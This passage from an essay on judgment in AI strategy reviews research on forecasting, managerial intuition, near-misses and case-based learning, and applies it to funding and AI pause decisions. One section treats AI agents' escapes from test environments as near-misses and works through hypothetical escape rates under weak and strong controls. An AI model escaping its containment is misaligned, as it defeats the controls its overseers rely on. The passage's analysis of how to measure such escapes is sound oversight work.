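Governments and companies also make large decisions that they rarely repeat and that take years to show results. A foreign minister may deal with only one or two civil wars in a career, and many chief executives buy a rival company only once. If such people judge well anyway, or have found rules that help them, AI strategists could learn from them. Ngo's comparison with emigrants and Cold War families assumes that this kind of experience carries over to AI strategy, which DiGiovanni doubts.

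### Experts against "more of the same"

For almost 20 years the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from political and economic experts, and he published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. According to Collins's notes on the book, also titled *Expert Political judgment*, a typical question asked experts to rate how likely each of three outcomes was, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. Tetlock and colleagues report that 284 experts made about 29,000 predictions.

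Cato Unbound reports that the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a formula that always predicted more of the same. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) say that reviewers have often exaggerated how badly the experts did. But they confirm that experts struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields, and to beat simple extrapolation when predicting changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Accuracy fell as predictions extended from one year ahead to three and five years, and it fell faster for some regions and questions than for others.

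In Tetlock's research, experts who disliked leaving a question open made less accurate forecasts than those who could tolerate doubt. They were also especially likely to overrate their long-range forecasts in their own field. The experts had little reason to try hard, since Tetlock had promised them anonymity.

Extrapolation works well in politics because most governments, policies and borders last from one year to the next. But Tetlock asked his experts what would happen, while a funder has to know what her grant would change, and she could be an excellent forecaster without knowing that. His results are a reason to distrust a strategist's confident long-range predictions, and they support simple rules for forecasting, but they are not evidence for a simple rule about which laboratories to fund.

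### Forecasts over 25 years

There is little good evidence on the accuracy of forecasts that reach ten years or more ahead, partly because a proper experiment takes at least that long, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked small groups a few long-range questions, and by 2022 he could score their answers. He asked how likely certain countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and how likely certain borders were to change. He chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gives forecasters a fair chance.

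The table compares specialists with educated generalists. The error is half the Brier score used earlier, so someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

| | Nuclear weapons | Borders and secession |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 42 | 40 |
| Changes within 25 years | 5 | 9 |
| Specialists' average error | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Generalists' average error | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Specialists' forecasts above 50% that proved wrong | 23% | 24% |
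| Generalists' forecasts above 50% that proved wrong | 45% | 27% |

Specialists were clearly better than non-specialists on questions about nuclear weapons, but no better on questions about borders. The nuclear specialists' error rose only from 0.02 at five years to 0.05 at 25 years, while errors about borders grew about two and a half times as fast.

The sample is tiny, with four nuclear specialists in 1988 and 11 in 1997. They spent about a minute on each country. The five nuclear changes are only three separate events, because Pakistan and North Korea count in both years. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they asked easy questions in a quiet period of history.

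Still, the nuclear specialists can't have learned their skill from the results of earlier 25-year forecasts, since they had hardly any to learn from. They probably relied on what they knew about how countries come to build bombs. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that answers to a few questions might be enough to reproduce their forecasts:

- Does the country have an active weapons program?
- Does it believe its survival is at risk?
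- Could alliances or treaties reassure it?
- Could sanctions, military strikes or economic help make it stop?

Two yeses followed by two noes mean a high risk. They proposed this simple rule after the events and didn't test it. Nobody has an equally good account of why borders change, which may be why specialists had no advantage there.

The finding fits DiGiovanni's view that understanding how something works can partly make up for a short record. Some questions in AI strategy resemble the nuclear ones. A very large data center needs scarce chips and a lot of electricity, so a specialist might predict fairly well which countries will have one in ten years. The question of whether a new laboratory will make its rivals more careful is more like the ones about borders. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that specialists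 and generalists still disagreed about the danger from AI after four months of discussion.

### Managers who trust their gut

The best-known evidence for intuition in business strategy comes from a survey that Naresh Khatri and Alvin Ng published in 2000. They asked senior managers of American computer, banking and utility companies how much they relied on intuition. Companies whose managers relied on it more performed better in unstable industries and worse in stable ones. This is the opposite of what Kahneman and Klein's conditions suggest, because a stable industry should be easier to learn.

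*Going with the Gut*, a study of intuition among top managers, points out two weaknesses in Khatri and Ng's survey. Only one manager answered for each company, using a three-question scale, and Khatri and Ng didn't control for how much analysis the companies also did. If the same person rates a company's intuition and its success, that person's general optimism can make the two ratings correlate. For example, if optimism accounts for a fifth of the variation in each rating and nothing else connects them, their correlation will be 0.2.

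Optimism can't easily explain why the link reversed in stable industries, but failed companies might. Suppose 100 companies in a volatile industry follow their managers' instincts, and half double in value while the other half go bankrupt. Another 100 companies plan carefully and grow by 10%. The instinctive companies gained nothing on average:

(50 × 100% − 50 × 100%) ÷ 100 = 0%.

A researcher who surveys the industry afterwards will find 50 instinctive companies that have all doubled in value. In a stable industry few companies go bankrupt, so the survey would be less misleading. Nobody knows how much this affected Khatri and Ng's result.

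Later studies haven't settled the matter. Sadler-Smith found in 2004 that companies did better when their managers preferred intuition, and that instability didn't affect this link. In 2007 Elbanna and Child found no clear link between intuition and results once they allowed for analysis, office politics and the company's circumstances. In 2013 they and Dayan linked intuition to more bad surprises. The strongest support comes from research on acquisitions, where Lou and colleagues found in 2024 that expert intuition went with better results. They questioned several people per company and also used objective records.

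For *Going with the Gut*, researchers interviewed 27 top managers in Britain about one strategic decision that had gone well and one that had gone badly. The managers said intuition had helped most when they had little time or information, and when they were buying another company. One finance chief had seven days to decide on a large acquisition. Intuition had often failed them when they entered new markets. One chief executive recalled that everyone had wanted to go ahead, but they had overlooked how complicated the market was and hadn't foreseen how competitors would react.

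The managers knew how each decision had turned out before they explained it, so they may have remembered good guesses as insight and bad ones as haste. In the successful cases, colleagues had also often questioned the intuition or checked it against figures, which may explain why those decisions succeeded. Much of the intuition about acquisitions concerned people. The finance chief relied on his sense of whether he could trust the other company's leaders, and he'd had many chances to learn whom to trust.

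AI strategy has the instability and shortage of information that these managers describe. But managers see their company's profits every year, while funders get no comparable measure of a laboratory's effect on safety. At most, the business studies support trusting the instincts about people that a funder has had many chances to test.

### Advice to executives

In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly soon after their joint paper, Kahneman and Klein applied their conditions to executives. Klein said that decisions to enter a market, buy a company or invest in research are not high-validity, but have enough structure for executives to listen to their intuition. He would treat a gut feeling as one piece of evidence and look for ways it could be wrong. Kahneman was warier of intuition, especially about unique problems. He worried that an executive might feel sure about a product without asking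 whether a rival was already ahead.

Kahneman also thought that companies tend to promote lucky risk-takers. If 1,000 managers each take five gambles with even odds, about 31 will win all five without any skill. Those managers and their colleagues may then credit the wins to excellent instincts. The founders of successful AI companies have been selected in a similar way, so outsiders can learn little about their judgment from their confidence.

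Klein and Kahneman disagree about checklists. Klein likes them for repetitive tasks, such as preparing an aircraft for takeoff, but thinks that in a confusing situation it takes expertise to tell whether an item applies. Kahneman thinks people need checklists most when validity is low, because a list can curb overconfidence. His items concern how people reached a decision: whether the information comes from several independent sources, where each number comes from, and whether the leader's opinion is influencing everyone else. He would also have people write down their conclusions before discussing them.

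A foundation could adopt such a list today. It could soon test the list by checking whether using it had revealed a shared source or an invented number, without waiting for the long-run results of its grants. But, as Klein warned, methods that reduce errors can also suppress valuable insights.

### Familiar parts of an unfamiliar move

In *Rational heuristics* (2011), Christopher Bingham and Kathleen Eisenhardt studied young technology companies from Finland, Singapore and the United States as they expanded abroad. Each country was new to the company, but entering it involved some of the same tasks as before, such as choosing a partner and finding first customers. The companies turned this experience into simple rules, first about which opportunities to take and how to pursue them, and later about timing and priorities. As they gained experience, they also dropped some rules and made others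 more general.

Bingham and Eisenhardt's study is good evidence that people can learn simple rules from fairly few decisions, but weaker evidence that the rules improved the results, because they followed only a small number of companies. Those companies also found out quite soon whether customers in a new country were buying, so the study supports rules drawn from repeated attempts with visible results, but offers little support for a rule that a funder makes up before her first grant.

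It also suggests approaching a decision that seems to have no precedent by looking for parts of it that do. A pause in AI training, for example, would be new, but several parts of it would resemble things people have done before.

| What a pause would require | Past cases | When people found out how it went |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals agree to stop | Research moratoriums and industry agreements | Within months |
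| Inspectors can tell whether they have stopped | Arms-control treaties | After years, and perhaps never if someone cheated well |
| The pause ends as planned | Temporary laws and emergency powers | At the deadline |
| Researchers use the time to make far more capable AI safe | None | Not yet |

Suppose a strategist who has studied these cases gives the first three parts chances of 70%, 60% and 80%, each assuming that the earlier parts went well. The chance that all three go well is

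0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 34%.

If the last part could have any chance from 10% to 90%, the chance that the whole plan works is between 3% and 30%. Her knowledge of treaties and moratoriums has ruled out great optimism, but most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the part for which she has no cases. Experience with the familiar parts is more useful for designing a pause than for deciding whether to have one. For example, it can show which kinds of inspection have failed.

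### Learning from one event or none

James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz asked in 1991 how organizations can learn from "samples of one or fewer". An airline has very few fatal crashes, for example, and an army may go decades without a battle. March and his colleagues described two ways to learn more from so few events: studying one event in great detail and from several points of view, and learning from near misses and imagined events.

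Tetlock and colleagues used the second method to check their own results. The nuclear specialists had given an average chance of 11% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and the generalists had said 18%. No one did, so the specialists scored better. A single attack in the first ten years would have reversed the ranking, giving the specialists an error of 0.85 on these questions and the generalists 0.73.

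The quiet years also show less than they seem to. If the true risk of nuclear war had been 5% a year, the chance of getting through 25 years without one would have been

0.95²⁵ ≈ 28%.

Someone who initially thought a 5% yearly risk and almost no risk were equally likely should still put the chance of the 5% risk at about 22%.

Near-misses can fill some of this gap, but March and his colleagues noted that they are ambiguous. When two aircraft almost collide, people can focus on how close they came to disaster or on the fact that the pilots avoided it. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found in experiments published in 2008 that people tend to favor the comforting interpretation. Participants judged the manager of a space mission about as favorably when luck had saved the mission as when nothing had gone wrong. In a simulation of driving a rover on Mars, people who knew that rovers had come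 through earlier danger unharmed were more willing to take the risk again. They seemed to feel safer even though the odds of damage hadn't changed.

Later work by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin suggests that people take more precautions when the description of a near-miss reminds them how easily the disaster could have happened. Since the same event can be described with or without that reminder, people's feelings after a near-miss are a poor guide to the risk.

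AI companies have had many near-misses, including most of the escapes from test environments described earlier. Suppose that agents escape in 20% of months if a company's controls are weak and in 2% if they are strong, and that one month with an escape in ten ends in serious harm. The chance of a month with an escape but no serious harm is then

weak controls: 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.18

strong controls: 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018.

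An engineer who first thought weak and strong controls equally likely should now be 91% sure that the controls are weak. If she records only that the month passed without serious harm, her estimate will instead fall to just under 50%. The company should therefore count escapes as well as harm.

A long series of harmless escapes would also give her evidence about the second risk. After 20 independent escapes without serious harm, she could be 95% confident that fewer than about 14% of such escapes cause serious harm. That estimate applies only to similar systems, and more capable ones might do more harm.

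Near-misses give funders a reason to distrust a feeling of safety. They offer little help in choosing between rules, because a funder can't rerun a grant the way safety engineers can rerun an incident.

### Many cases that each fit only in part

The educational psychologist Rand Spiro and his colleagues developed cognitive flexibility theory in the 1980s for subjects where no two cases are quite alike. Their early work was on medical students, who often held on to explanations that were too simple. Many believed that a failing heart pumps weakly because its muscle has stretched too far, an idea that comes from experiments on isolated muscle. Spiro's remedy was for students to revisit many cases from different angles and combine pieces of several old cases to understand each new one.

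Commoncog's *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked*, an essay for business readers, calls such subjects ill-structured, meaning that the same concept looks very different from case to case. For example, a competitive advantage in software may have little in common with one in shipping. An ill-structured subject need not be wicked in Hogarth's sense, because people may still find out how their decisions turned out.

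Michael Jacobson and Spiro tested the theory in 1995 with students who were learning how technology changes society. One group worked through cases that a computer program linked by several themes, and another drilled the facts. The group that drilled remembered more facts, but the group that studied the linked cases did better on new problems. The subject is close to AI strategy, but a teacher could mark the students' answers, while nobody can mark a strategist's answer about the long-run effect of a pause in AI development.

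The theory suggests comparing an AI pause with several past cases at once. In 1974, leading biologists called for a halt to some gene-splicing experiments, and other researchers largely complied until scientists agreed on safety rules at a conference the next year. But they were a small community with little money at stake. Nuclear inspectors' long experience of checking large facilities might help with data centers, but a model's files are much easier to copy than uranium. After 1987, countries phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but companies could develop substitutes to sell, while AI companies have no obvious substitute for more capable models.

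Someone who knew only the gene-splicing case might adopt the rule "scientists will stop if their leaders ask them to". The other cases show what that rule leaves out, but not how much weight to give each case. A person who already opposes a pause can always add the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program, which it expanded after signing a treaty that banned such weapons. Spiro's work is therefore a reason to be wary of any general rule about moratoriums, and of an instinct formed on one memorable example, but it doesn't settle whether to back this pause.

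If she does back it, she could note next to each of her dated predictions the past case it is based on. Many investors keep similar journals of their decisions, according to Commoncog. If rivals later refuse to sign or inspectors miss a hidden data center, she can then see which comparison misled her.
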